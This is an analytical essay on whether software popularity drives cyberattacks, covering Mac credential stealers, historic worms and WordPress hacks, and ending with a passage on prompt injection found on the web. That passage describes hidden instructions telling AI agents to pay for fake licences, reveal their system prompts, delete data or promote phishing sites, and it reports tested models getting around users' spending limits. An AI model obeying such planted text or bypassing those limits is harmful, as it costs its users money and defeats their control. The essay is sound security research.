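The main criminal threat to Mac users is now the *credential stealer*, a program that copies passwords and other valuable data and sends them to the attacker. Atomic Stealer, also called AMOS, became publicly known in April 2023. Cyble's *Threat Actor Selling New Atomic macOS (AMOS) Stealer on Telegram* describes an offer to rent it for $1,000 a month, including an installer, a website for managing victims and tools for breaking into cryptocurrency wallets. By May 2024 the rent was $3,000 a month, according to Sophos' *Atomic macOS Stealer leads sensitive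 data theft on macOS*. Renters can use the stolen data themselves or sell it on criminal markets.

Early renters often bought advertisements that led to fake versions of popular programs. In a newer method, called ClickFix, attackers persuade victims to run the attack themselves. Microsoft describes pages that offer help with common Mac problems, such as low disk space, and include a command for the reader to run. Sophos' *Why AMOS matters* traces one such attack. The command the victim pasted into Terminal, the Mac program for typed instructions, downloaded a script that asked for the Mac's password and checked that it was correct. The script then fetched the stealer and removed the label that triggers macOS's warning about downloaded files. The stealer collected saved passwords, notes, wallet data and the browser files that keep people logged in to websites.

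Atomic also has competitors, such as MacSync, another Mac stealer sold as a service (Bauri, 2026, *MacSync*). The Center for Internet Security's *MacSync Stealer Campaign Impacting U.S. SLTT macOS Users* reports that MacSync has affected state and local governments in the United States. *Atomic macOS (AMOS) Stealer Activity* (Duncan, 2026) reports that Atomic was still spreading through deceptive setup guides in September 2026.

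The number of people these programs have robbed is harder to determine. Stealers made up more than half of Sophos's Mac detections over six months in 2024. Atomic accounted for almost 40% of Sophos's Mac protection updates in 2025, and later for almost half of customers' reports of Mac stealers over three months. Detections show what Sophos's software found on its customers' machines. Updates also depend on how often criminals alter their malware, and reports depend on customers noticing a problem. All three figures are shares, so they could rise even if the total amount of Mac malware were falling.

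Counts can also rise because people are looking harder. In early 1992, news stories warned that a virus called Michelangelo would destroy data on March 6. Reports of PC viruses reached record levels in the two weeks before that date, which White and colleagues found was because so many people had checked their computers. Another virus, Stoned, turned up about three times as often as Michelangelo. Publicity about Atomic could inflate reports of Mac malware in the same way. The rent is better evidence of demand because criminals have to pay it, although the advertised price doesn't show how many renters the seller has.

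### What made Macs worth attacking

Market share alone is a poor explanation for the growth in stealers. The price of renting Atomic tripled in a year, and nothing suggests that the Mac's share grew nearly as fast. Wealthier victims may be part of the answer. Researchers at Moonlock found Atomic campaigns in more than 120 countries, with the United States, France, Italy, the United Kingdom and Canada the most affected, according to Red Hot Cyber. These are rich countries, but Macs are also unusually common in some of them, so either wealth or the Mac's popularity could explain the pattern.

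Cryptocurrency makes each victim more valuable, because a thief can empty a wallet without a money mule and the owner's bank can't reverse the transfer. At the prices Herley reported for infected computers, $100 to $180 per thousand, a criminal would need roughly 17,000 to 30,000 new victims a month to pay Atomic's $3,000 monthly rent. If stolen passwords and wallets earned him an average of $30 per victim, he would need 100. This difference matters more for attacks on Macs, because a criminal who needs 100 victims a month can find them on either platform, while one who needs 30,000 may find enough only on Windows. Cryptocurrency doesn't explain why criminals would prefer Macs, since Windows users have wallets too.

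Kits and tricks both existed in 2011, so neither can be the whole explanation. But Atomic's renters get more than buyers of the 2011 kit did, including tools aimed at wallets, and they can sell what they steal in a large market for stolen data. With ClickFix, they also don't need to find a flaw in macOS or wait for Apple to be late with a fix. Microsoft adds that stealers written in Python can be reused on different operating systems with little extra work. These changes happened close together, and we can't tell from the available counts how much each contributed.

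### A percentage, a gradual rise or a number of victims

The record doesn't support a sharp percentage threshold. MacDefender, Flashback and Atomic arrived years apart, all while the Mac had less than one-sixth of worldwide sales. A gradual rise fits better. According to the Forbes article on MacSurfer, Kaspersky's count of Mac malware climbed from almost none in 2003 to around 250 in April 2012, while the Mac's share was also growing. But the later growth in stealers was too fast for changes in share to explain, and the long quiet before 2011 shows that more users don't necessarily bring more attacks.

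The claim holds up best when it is about how many valuable victims a criminal can reach, compared with the cost of reaching them. Suppose a criminal already runs a fake download site that infects Windows users. The site gets 100,000 visitors a month, 1% of the Mac users who visit would run the malware, and each victim is worth $40. Renting a Mac stealer for $3,000 covers its cost if at least 7,500 visitors use Macs, or 7.5% of the total. If the site gets a million visitors, he still needs 7,500 Mac users, but that is only 0.75% of the total. Some criminals do attack both platforms, since Sophos found web servers that held both Atomic and a Windows stealer.

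Market share matters in this example because it determines how many visitors have Macs. But as with the cost of switching platforms, criminals with a wider reach can profit at a lower percentage. Smaller operations can follow as rents fall or victims become more valuable, so attacks can become common without the platform passing a single tipping point.

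## Comparisons across servers, phones and websites

Too much changed during the Mac's history to isolate the effect of its market share. Another approach is to compare platforms that attackers could choose between at the same time. If they choose by popularity, the most common platform should have the most victims and rare software hardly any. Two worms in the early 2000s seemed to contradict both predictions.

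### Code Red and the second most popular web server

A web server is a program that sends a site's pages to its visitors. In July 2001 Apache, a free web server, ran 58.7% of the 31.3 million sites surveyed by the research company Netcraft, and Microsoft's servers ran 25.9%, according to The Register's *Netcraft's July 2001 Web Survey* (2001). That month the Code Red worm attacked Microsoft's server, IIS, but not Apache. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, counted 359,104 infected computers in about 13 hours, with more than 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak.

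This is weaker evidence against the popularity explanation than it looks, because Netcraft was counting websites, and a worm infects computers. Hosting companies put many Apache sites on one machine to save money, while people who ran their own site often used Windows. Webster (2001), in *Netcraft Web Server Survey Results for September Out*, reports that when Netcraft counted computers instead, 49.6% of those running websites used Windows. Some of those Windows computers may have run Apache, so IIS's share was probably lower, but IIS was still a much bigger target than its share of websites suggests.

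IIS was also unusually easy to attack. Netcraft (2001) found that more than 60% of the IIS sites it tested that June were vulnerable. If the same share of all IIS sites was vulnerable, about 16% of the web was open to attack through IIS. A flaw in Apache would have had to affect more than a quarter of Apache sites to expose as many sites.

One version of Code Red spread much better than another, and market share can't explain the difference because both attacked the same installed base of IIS servers. Both versions tried random internet addresses, but in the first, the random number generator always started from the same value, so every copy tried the same addresses in the same order. The later version, which infected the 359,104 computers, searched more efficiently because it gave each copy a different starting value.

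In 2002, researchers found a serious flaw in Apache. Netcraft reported that more than 6 million sites upgraded within about a week, which left around 14 million potentially vulnerable. But the first worm to exploit the flaw worked only on Apache servers running FreeBSD, one of several operating systems Apache supported. Apache's share of websites therefore overstated how many computers a single attack could infect.

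### A worm with 12,000 possible victims

The Witty worm of March 2004 attacked a much rarer product, a family of firewall programs from Internet Security Systems. Only about 12,000 computers were vulnerable, according to CAIDA (2004), an internet research group in San Diego, and the worm infected most of them within 45 minutes. In *Witty once more*, a post on F-Secure's blog, Mikko (2004) argues that 12,000 is too low because some machines broke down before outsiders could detect the infection and others were behind a second firewall. Even several times that number would have been a tiny fraction of the computers on the internet.

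Witty could spread among so few computers because trying an address required almost no resources. Each copy sent itself to random addresses out of about 4.3 billion, so roughly one attempt in 358,000 reached a vulnerable machine. At the average speed CAIDA measured, 357 attempts a second, a copy would find one about every 17 minutes, or about every six minutes at the average speed during the worm's peak. Witty also damaged the hard disk after every 20,000 attempts and eventually crashed the computer, but half of the infected machines were still active after 12 hours, which left plenty of time to infect others.

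The attacker also avoided the slow start of earlier worms. Witty infected 110 computers in its first ten seconds, far too many for a single copy to have found by chance. Whoever released it must have had a list of vulnerable machines or already controlled some of them.

CAIDA concluded that an automated attack could exploit a remotely accessible flaw in "any minimally popular piece of software". Witty supports this as a claim about the spread threshold, but it provides little evidence about profit because it destroyed data and had no obvious way of making money. To break even, a thief who spent $20,000 on an attack that could reach only 12,000 machines would have to make at least $1.67 from each, and more if the attack failed on some.

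A rare product can still attract attackers if its users have something valuable. OpenEMR is free medical-records software used by an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers, who serve more than 200 million patients. In November 2026 the security company VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in it and set up decoy copies in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that the first attacks arrived within a day. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses. The attackers stole database passwords and installed programs that would let them return.

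The difficulty of finding OpenEMR's flaws had probably protected it more than its low market share had. VulnCheck's announcement removed much of that difficulty, so a small group of attackers could have found the software worth attacking even if it had gained no users. Its medical records might be worth stealing, but attacks on decoys can't show whether anyone made money from real records.

### Two kinds of phone

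Android and the iPhone differ in both popularity and how freely owners can install apps. Android runs most of the world's smartphones and lets people install apps from outside Google's store. Apple has traditionally limited iPhone owners to its own App Store, with some exceptions in recent years.

iPhones make up about 27% of smartphones, by AV-Comparatives' figure. As with the Mac, if criminals all chose the better target, they might ignore the iPhone despite that large share, even if it were no harder to attack.

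Comparing the iPhone with the Mac is more informative, because Apple makes both and many people own both. Even with only two billion smartphones in use, a 27% share would mean 540 million iPhones, several times the number of Macs. The iPhone's share of smartphones is also larger than the Mac's share of computers. Atomic, a credential stealer for the Mac, depends on victims installing a program from a website or pasting a command into Terminal. Most iPhone owners can't do either, so a similar stealer can't spread the same way to most iPhones, although on popularity alone it should be a better business there.

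This suggests that control over installation protects the iPhone more than its market share does. The Symbian outbreak in China also relied on people installing a fake app. Other differences could contribute too. Phones isolate apps from each other more strictly than computers do, and a thief may find different things on a phone than on a computer.

### Hacked websites

Most website owners use ready-made publishing software, such as WordPress. ITPro's *90% of hacked CMS sites in 2018 were powered by WordPress* (2019) reports the security company Sucuri's analysis of 18,302 infected websites. WordPress accounted for 90% of the hacked sites that used publishing software, although its market share was about 60%.

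We can use these figures to compare the risk per site. Suppose 600 of 1,000 sites use WordPress, and attackers hack 100 of the 1,000, including 90 that use WordPress. They have hacked 15% of the WordPress sites but only 10 of the other 400, or 2.5%, so a WordPress site is six times as likely to be hacked as one of the others. For 2017, when WordPress accounted for 83% of hacked sites, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 3.3. WordPress's market share had been roughly constant for several years, so something else must explain the increase in the ratio.

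Sucuri's sample may also be unrepresentative. If WordPress site owners were more likely to ask the company for help, WordPress would be overrepresented in the sample even if its sites were no easier to hack. They may also have had less technical experience, or installed more add-ons with their own security flaws.

*Case-control studies* can account for some of these differences. Researchers choose a group of hacked servers and a group of ordinary ones, then compare how common a feature is in each. Suppose 60 of 100 hacked servers and 40 of 100 ordinary ones use a program. The odds of using it are 60 to 40 in the first group and 40 to 60 in the second, which gives an odds ratio of 2.25. If researchers know the servers' other features, they can check whether the difference remains among otherwise similar servers.

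Vasek (2014) presented *Hacking is not random*, a study of what makes a web server more likely to be compromised. In the published study, Vasek, Wadleigh and Moore found that compromise was more common among sites whose publishing software had a larger market share. This correlation supports the popularity explanation but doesn't establish that popularity causes compromise.

The study's most surprising result was that servers with outdated software were less likely to be compromised than those with current versions. One possible reason is that few sites still use any particular old version. Suppose an attack costs $2,000 to write and each hacked site is worth $1. An attack that works on 1% of the million sites with the current version brings in $10,000. An attack on an old version might work on 5% of sites, but if only 20,000 sites use that version, it brings in $1,000 and loses money. The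 number of sites using a version would then matter more than WordPress's total market share.

Being old does not make software safe, however. Vasek found that fewer than 5% of hacked WordPress sites updated afterwards, and that those that did were hacked again about half as often. The update may not explain the whole difference, because owners who update after a break-in may also change the passwords and remove whatever the attacker left behind.

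The company that hosts a site can also affect the result. In *Herding Vulnerable Cats*, Tajalizadehkhoob, van Goethem and colleagues (2017) treat security in shared hosting as a joint responsibility of the provider, which controls much of the server's configuration, and the customers, who manage their own sites. If careless providers host a disproportionate number of WordPress sites, researchers who ignore hosting will attribute some of the providers' mistakes to WordPress.

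### Why criminals reuse old attacks

The cost of writing an attack gives criminals a reason to keep using the ones they have. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, worked out when it pays to write another. Their attacker uses an *exploit*, code that takes advantage of a particular flaw. If there are N machines and a fraction θ have the flaw, the number still open to attack after t years is

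Nθe^(−λt)

where λ is the rate at which people fix their machines. Allodi and colleagues cite research showing that it can take more than six months to fix 90% of vulnerable machines. If it takes exactly six months, λ is about 4.6. Of a million vulnerable machines, 100,000 would remain after six months and 10,000 after a year.

The old exploit goes on earning the same amount whether or not the attacker writes a new one. A new exploit therefore has to pay for itself from machines that the old one can't reach. From the model's equations, this requires

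M × r/(λ + δ) > C

where M is the number of additional machines, r is the yearly income from each, C is the cost of the exploit and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. If each machine earns $2 a year and δ is 0.1, it will bring in about 43 cents in total before its owner fixes the flaw. An exploit that costs $20,000 therefore needs about 47,000 additional machines to break even.

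An exploit for a second flaw in the same version of a program reaches no additional machines, so it loses money unless it costs nothing to write. An exploit for a flaw in another widely used version may reach many more. Under the formula alone, the attacker should write the new exploit immediately or never. Allodi and colleagues derive a waiting period by adding a condition on how much the attacker must gain from each further delay.

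The researchers tested their predictions with records that the security company Symantec had collected from more than a million computers over periods of up to three years. Each of the 2.3 million observations covered two successive attacks and recorded the flaws they exploited, the number of days between the attacks and the number of machines that received both. The researchers checked whether the second attack used the same flaw, a different flaw in the same software version or a flaw in another version.

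Repeated attacks on the same flaw were the most common kind in every category of software. In browser plug-ins, attackers were also more likely to move to another version than to use a second flaw in the same one, as the model predicts. In server software, the two were about equally likely. Internet Explorer's apparent exception was due to a single pair of similar flaws. The exploit for one was essentially a rearranged copy of the exploit for the other, so it would have taken almost no effort to write.

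Attackers also changed exploits slowly. The next attack on a machine was more likely to use the old flaw than a new one until about 800 days had passed, and about 20% of attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploits. Allodi and Massacci (2015), in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, had earlier estimated that attackers use an exploit for two years before replacing it. Both papers used Symantec's records, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

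Allodi and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations for the pattern. Only a few people may have been able to write reliable exploits, or criminals may have had trouble finding suppliers for the other parts of an attack. The data covered only Symantec's customers. The fullest ordinary regression explained 13% of the variation in the number of machines attacked, and a version without information about users, such as their country, explained only 1.7%. The researchers couldn't measure the effect of installed base directly because they didn't know how many machines had each flaw.

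Recent attacks fit the prediction about reuse better than the one about slow adoption. The *2025 Talos Year in Review*, by security researchers at the networking company Cisco, ranks a flaw disclosed only three weeks before the end of 2025 as the year's most targeted. A 12-year-old flaw ranked seventh. The attacks on OpenEMR also depart from the model, because attackers used eight flaws in one product within weeks. Different attackers may each have used one or two, or the exploits may have been so cheap that it hardly mattered if the extra ones reached no additional machines.

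### Twice as many flaws

VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 newly recorded flaws by mid-November 2026, more than double the total for 2025, according to Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*. The company says that researchers found most of them with AI's help. If a shortage of known flaws had been holding criminals back, this increase should have helped them a great deal. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the share attackers exploit stayed at about 1.4%.

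If the share of flaws that are exploited stays constant, the number exploited doubles when the total does. There were about 48,000 recorded flaws in 2025, and 1.4% of that is about 670. The same percentage of 100,000 is 1,400, close to the 1,363 that VulnCheck had listed as exploited so far in 2026. If organisations can fix only a certain number of dangerous flaws each year, a constant share still leaves them worse off as the total grows.

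Other counts show smaller increases. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that recorded flaws rose by 105% over a year, but additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by only 37%. By these figures, the exploited share fell by about a third. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). At that pace, the 2026 total would be about two-thirds higher than the 2025 total.

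Part of the disagreement comes from what each list includes and when its compilers add a flaw. The share of recorded flaws that are exploited is also hard to interpret, because the number of recorded flaws can rise without any change in the software. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of attacks, deliberately does not calculate this share. Its stated reason is that more organisations can now assign official numbers to flaws, which increases the number of recorded flaws but not of attacks.

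Microsoft's monthly updates provide a better test, because its installed base can't have changed much within a few months. Microsoft averaged about 100 security advisories a month before June 2026. Hinton reports 975 in September and 1,415 in October, but when the updates came out, attackers had exploited only three of September's and one of October's. They may exploit some of the others later. Still, a tenfold increase in known flaws in some of the world's most popular software did not produce nearly as large an increase in flaws under attack at the time of release.

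Criminals may be adopting new exploits faster, even if they still ignore most flaws. According to Cornelißen, VulnCheck's median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The *SoK* review, however, found no noticeable change in the time to the first listed attack. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers figures from another company, Rapid7. If 71% of exploited flaws were attacked within a week, the median would be under seven days, so Rapid7 and VulnCheck must be counting different sets of flaws.

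None of these totals shows whether popular software accounts for most of the exploited flaws. To find out, researchers would need to know how many copies of each flawed program were in use. The figures could be explained by criminals ignoring either rare software or flaws that are hard to exploit.

### What attacks cost to buy

Prices could show how much buyers value a large installed base. All else being equal, an attack that worked on ten times as many machines would be worth about ten times as much to someone who could reach them all. Criminals sell *exploit kits*, collections of exploits that attack the computers of people who visit a web page. Shim, Allodi and Massacci monitored criminal markets around 2012 and found, in *Crime Pays If You Are Just an Average Hacker*, that a kit usually cost $1,500 to $2,500 a year. Some new kits contained exploits for flaws more than five years old.

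The first crime kit for the Mac cost $1,000 in 2011. Macs made up just over 5% of computers worldwide, so there were about 18 other computers for every Mac, nearly all running Windows. If buyers used the exploit kits mainly against Windows and paid in proportion to the number of computers, the Mac kit should have cost only about $80 to $140, so its seller was asking roughly 7 to 12 times as much per computer as the sellers of the exploit kits.

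The two products are not directly comparable. An exploit kit breaks into computers, while the Mac kit built malware that the buyer still had to get onto victims' computers. The exploit kits were sold as yearly licences, and $1,000 was only the Mac seller's asking price. But the comparison shows why price alone can't measure the value of an installed base. A buyer will pay no more than he expects to earn from the product, and in the long run a seller will accept no less than it costs to make. Competition among many sellers pushes the price towards that cost. A high price may therefore mean that a platform has many valuable users, that it is hard to attack or that only one person sells the tool.

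Rewards that software companies pay for reports of flaws have the same problem. The average reward of $501 that Carlini and colleagues cited is about 0.05 cents per user, even for a company with a million users. But we can't infer what a criminal would pay from a company's reward, since the company is buying a report, not a working attack.

### How much popularity explains

Popularity's share of the blame is hard to calculate from the WordPress figures. WordPress had 1.5 times as many sites as all its rivals combined, but nine times as many hacked ones. The larger number of sites directly accounts for a factor of 1.5, which leaves a sixfold difference in risk per site. Popularity may also explain part of that difference, because criminals have more reason to write tools for WordPress. Add-ons, inexperienced owners, careless hosts and Sucuri's choice of sites could contribute too, and the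 figures don't show how much each does.

The effect of popularity can look like a difference in security. If attackers write better tools for WordPress because it has more sites, a larger fraction of their attacks will succeed, and WordPress will appear less secure. Controlling for how easily a platform is hacked would then hide part of popularity's effect, but without that control, the comparison would attribute to popularity the effects of flaws that had nothing to do with WordPress's size.

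In the other cases, differences between platforms often mattered as much as the number of users. IIS had many badly maintained servers, which made it a good target for Code Red even though Apache ran more websites. Apple's control over installation seems to have protected hundreds of millions of iPhones from a kind of theft that affects Macs, even though there are far fewer Macs. The evidence that popularity matters is better for versions of the same program, because the attackers, possible profits and necessary skills are more alike.

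A device's position in a network can also matter more to attackers than how common it is. *Network edge devices*, such as the firewalls and routers that connect an organisation to the internet, are much less common than computers and phones. But they made up 191 (28%) of the 672 products affected by newly exploited flaws in 2025, according to *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025* (2026). Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026) reports that networking equipment accounts for 24% of the flaws on its list of those under attack. An attacker who takes over one of these devices may be able to reach everything behind it, so a few thousand of them can be worth more than a million home computers.

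## Prompt injection found on the web and sold on criminal forums

Researchers have found thousands of instructions planted for AI agents, but far fewer attempted crimes. Whoever plants an instruction may be a thief, a blogger playing a joke, or a publisher trying to keep agents away. Even a thief may never make money from it, and proven losses are harder still to find.

### A census of planted instructions

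Khodayari and colleagues made the largest public count. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a free archive of the public web. That half held 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). The researchers collected phrases that earlier studies had found in injections, such as orders to disregard previous instructions, and swapped in synonyms to make 3,963 variants. These matched text in 27,860 places.

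Many of these matches came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers grouped the matches by wording and position, examined samples of the larger groups and checked the unresolved cases individually. They judged whether each text worked as an instruction to a machine or only quoted one. They skipped this test for headers, the technical information a server sends with a page but a browser doesn't display, and accepted every match there as genuine. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

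The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that catalogue machines connected to the internet, which raised the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. The larger collection is useful for studying what people write, but it is weak evidence of how common injections are, because the extra cases came from searching for injections directly.

People mostly reuse the same few texts. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the 15,387 injections into 363 templates, and 54 accounted for 95% of the cases. The most common template, a request for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times on 373 hosts. Another, an instruction to repeat a fixed string indefinitely, appeared on 1,018 hosts, almost always on only one page per host.

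### Why most of it was not criminal

Site operators had placed 9,731 of the 12,075 injections from Common Crawl, or about 81%. Another 18% came from people who had posted material on someone else's platform, such as a job advertisement, and about 2% from users, for instance in comments. This alone doesn't make the injections innocent, since a thief who builds a fake website is also its operator. Their purposes tell us more:

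| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting or degrading an AI system's work | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replacing the task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a site, product or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

The rows add up to more than 15,387 because some injections had more than one purpose. Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but nearly all the injections in that row ask for nonsense, such as random strings. They mainly target *scrapers*, programs that copy material from websites in bulk. Disrupting a scraper may satisfy an annoyed site owner, but it doesn't make money.

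Owners who want to detect AI visitors often ask them to include a particular word in a reply, which exposes automated sign-ups and job applications. Owners who promote something have a commercial motive, but most want a recommendation or a good review. Of the 13 attempts to steal data, nine asked only for the developer's standing instructions and four asked for other secrets. Another 157 injections, classed in the table as disruption, contained commands such as one to delete a database. These could do serious damage, but the person who planted them would not profit directly.

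The injections were also long-lived. Of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. This is consistent with site owners adding a line and leaving it there. But an archive is also more likely to capture pages that stay up longer. A crawler that visits an address once a month has only about a 10% chance of catching a fraudulent page that stays up for three days. The census could therefore include nearly all the long-running jokes but miss most of the short-lived frauds.

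### What a search for known phrases misses

The search phrases influenced the results. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections tried to replace the model's task outright, but many of the phrases they searched for were orders to do that. A page that presents a payment as the normal way to fix a software error might not contain any of these phrases. The heavy reuse of a few templates may also partly reflect the choice of phrases, because unusual wording was less likely to match.

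The method can also miss injections in other languages, disguised spellings and text inside images. A site operator could show an injection only to AI agents and send the archive's crawler a harmless page. Common Crawl also leaves out most pages behind a login. The researchers therefore call their count a lower bound.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported more elaborate disguises in March 2026. One page contained 24 separate injection attempts. Its author had put invisible characters inside words, replaced letters with lookalikes from other alphabets and encoded some text so that it became readable only after the page loaded. A search for ordinary phrases would miss many of these attempts.

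The two studies also report different rates of hidden injections. Khodayari and colleagues classified almost nine in ten as invisible to human visitors. In Unit 42's data, the most common method was plain visible text, at 38%. The researchers probably collected different kinds of injection, since the web is unlikely to have changed that much in a few months. Neither set of percentages should therefore be generalized to all planted text.

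### A 32% rise in malicious pages

Google ran a similar search on several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. Its researchers looked for known phrases, used the Gemini model to judge the intent of each match and then checked the results by hand. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the number of matches classed as malicious rose by 32%.

Google didn't publish the numbers behind this percentage. It described the attempts at data theft as few, so the rise could be from 50 cases to 66, for example. At that rate, the count would triple in a year but could still be small.

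The increase in the malicious category shows growing interest in harmful instructions, but it doesn't establish that more people were trying to make money from them. The category includes instructions for an agent to delete the files on its user's computer, and Google thought most of the people writing these instructions were running experiments or playing pranks. One apparent attempt at theft was a website author's experiment.

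### Pages that ask for money

Unit 42 classified about 6% of the injections in its data as attempts at unauthorised transactions, though it published only percentages. Its examples include hidden requests for agents to buy a subscription, make a donation and send $5,000 through PayPal.

The $5,000 request is also among the ten injections that the security company Forcepoint published in April 2026. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani argues that the exact amount and step-by-step directions show that its author meant it for immediate use. These details are equally consistent with a joke. A thief would probably know that a demand for $5,000 is more likely to need a person's approval than a demand for $3.

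Several of Forcepoint's other examples look like the work of ordinary site owners. One is a request for AI systems to credit the site's author and mention cows, and another is labelled a joke. A third is a request for a secret key, but it also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking puzzle. Forcepoint found all ten by searching for four phrases, so it would have missed a fraud that used different wording.

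The same template appears on several domains, which Sewani suggests is a sign of organised tools. That is possible, but copying is a simpler explanation, since the census shows that site owners also copy each other's jokes and protests. Help Net Security reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint later called its ten finds "working attacks", but its original report doesn't show that any agent obeyed them.

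The best evidence of an attempted business comes from the security company Zscaler, which reported two campaigns in July 2026. The first is the fake documentation page that told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key, supposedly to fix a software error. The instructions were in off-screen text and in a summary intended for search engines. An agent could pay by card or cryptocurrency, and after a cryptocurrency payment the page displayed a fake key.

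Mascellino notes that the attackers also manipulated search results so that agents would be more likely to find their pages. Zscaler linked the first campaign to ten code repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and each repository was connected to its own website. Judging by their names, the repositories offer tools for monitoring the release of new trainers, getting restaurant reservations and automating visa applications. People might give these tasks to an agent with a payment card, so the choice of bait could raise the density of profitable victims among the agents that visit.

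The operator may have chosen the price just as carefully. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Zscaler's Amit Banker suggests that payments of $1 to $5 are small enough to avoid fraud alerts and stay within an agent's spending limit. But one of the ten websites also appears in Unit 42's report, where it offers running shoes for $45, so the operator was apparently trying more than one price.

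The three companies reported about 15 websites with instructions for agents to send money. Ten were part of the first campaign Zscaler described, and two others shared a PayPal account, so as few as five operators could be behind all 15 sites.

### Injections that use the agent to reach a person

Other frauds don't require the agent to have any money. The second campaign Zscaler described imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text instructed AI systems to treat the fake site as the official one and rank it first. An assistant that followed these instructions would send its user to the fake site, where the thief could try an ordinary fraud. This could work even if the assistant had no authority to act, because people might trust its recommendation.

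The page with 24 injection attempts worked similarly. It advertised glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. To get the page in front of human shoppers, the injections instructed any AI system reviewing advertisements to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this had worked against a reviewing system in use.

Testers have found the same weakness in a bank's AI assistant. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes an attack that began with a €0.02 transfer to a customer, with a prompt injection in the payment description. When the customer later asked the assistant about recent transactions, it read the description and presented a convincing phishing message.

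Bunq has more than 20 million customers, and an injection that worked on its assistant might have worked against many of them. Sending two cents each to 100,000 people would cost €2,000, although the attacker would also need their account details and have to deceive them. This was a demonstration, and the testers worked with the bank to fix the problem, but such an attack could interest criminals because it costs so little.

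### Tools for rent

If criminals pay for injection tools, they presumably expect to earn more than the tools cost. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, describes tools advertised on closed criminal forums for about $150 a month and up. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing injections. Sellers were also planning to put injections in online advertisements.

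One tool wrote an email with extra instructions in white text on a white background. Another produced meeting invitations that appeared in the recipient's calendar even if the recipient hadn't accepted them. If an agent summarised the meeting, it might also follow an instruction to upload financial data and then delete the evidence. Unlike in ordinary phishing, the recipient wouldn't have to click anything.

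Proofpoint was more cautious about whether the tools worked. One PDF contained an instruction to send the attacker all the victim's spreadsheets, but it was in a part of the file that an agent might never read. The company had not yet seen criminals use hidden text in emails regularly or on a large scale. Its researchers speculated that criminals had little reason to change methods while deceiving people still worked well.

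A criminal choosing between hijacking agents and deceiving people directly faces a new version of the choice between platforms, and compares the profit from each. Agents could become common and remain easy to hijack without crossing the switching threshold, as long as ordinary fraud paid better. The threshold would fall if people became harder to deceive, even if agents stayed the same.

The price is only weak evidence of profit. A seller can advertise a tool that nobody rents, and an injection generator may be cheap because it is easy to make. The rent for Atomic, the Mac credential stealer, tripled in about a year. If injection tools made money for their renters, we might expect the sellers to stay in business and raise their prices too. We can't tell from a single set of prices from July whether anyone renewed a subscription.

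The advertised examples also leave the renter to turn stolen data into money. They mostly collect financial data, spreadsheets and passwords, which the renter has to sort and then sell or use for another fraud. A renter who already trades in stolen data could probably do this more easily than a beginner.

### Using AI and attacking AI

Criminals seem mostly interested in using AI rather than attacking it. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes forum members selling access to AI models, advertising voice bots for telephone fraud and offering fake personalities for romance scams. Since January 2026, they had also posted more offers to hire or work with people who could operate AI tools for them. Sophos gives no examples of a trade in injection tools.

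This doesn't contradict Proofpoint's findings. Most of the dated posts in Sophos' account are from March and April, and the trade may have started later or on different forums. Sophos had not tested the sellers' claims, and some of the criminals were sceptical. The comparison suggests that injection was a small specialty within a much larger market.

Other companies give a similar impression. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes criminals using AI mainly to speed up routine work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers have moved towards using generative AI on an industrial scale. Google's search of the web for prompt injections, published weeks earlier, had found mostly crude ones. Google therefore saw criminals adopting AI as a tool much faster than they were attacking other people's AI.

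The difference also matters when news reports describe an "AI attack". Ubergizmo's *Single-Prompt Cyberattack* (2026) reports that criminals used autonomous AI tools to steal the details of 185,000 payment cards from payment platforms. The criminals used the AI themselves, so the case is not evidence that prompt injection pays.

### The search for a victim

None of the web searches identified a person or company that had lost money because an agent followed planted text. Khodayari et al. and Zscaler tested AI models on injections they had found, and some models followed them, but these tests involved no real victims.

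The wallet in Zscaler's first campaign offers a rare chance to look for payments. It had received payments larger than the page requested, so Zscaler thought the operator might have used it in earlier frauds. But the page also accepted cards, and card payments would not appear in the wallet, so an empty wallet would not prove that the campaign had failed. According to Unit 42, the running-shoe site told agents to prefer a card.

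Several reports from late 2026 sound closer to a confirmed theft:

- PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) describes a test by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale. Nine of the ten models they tested got around spending limits set by users, but no criminal was involved.
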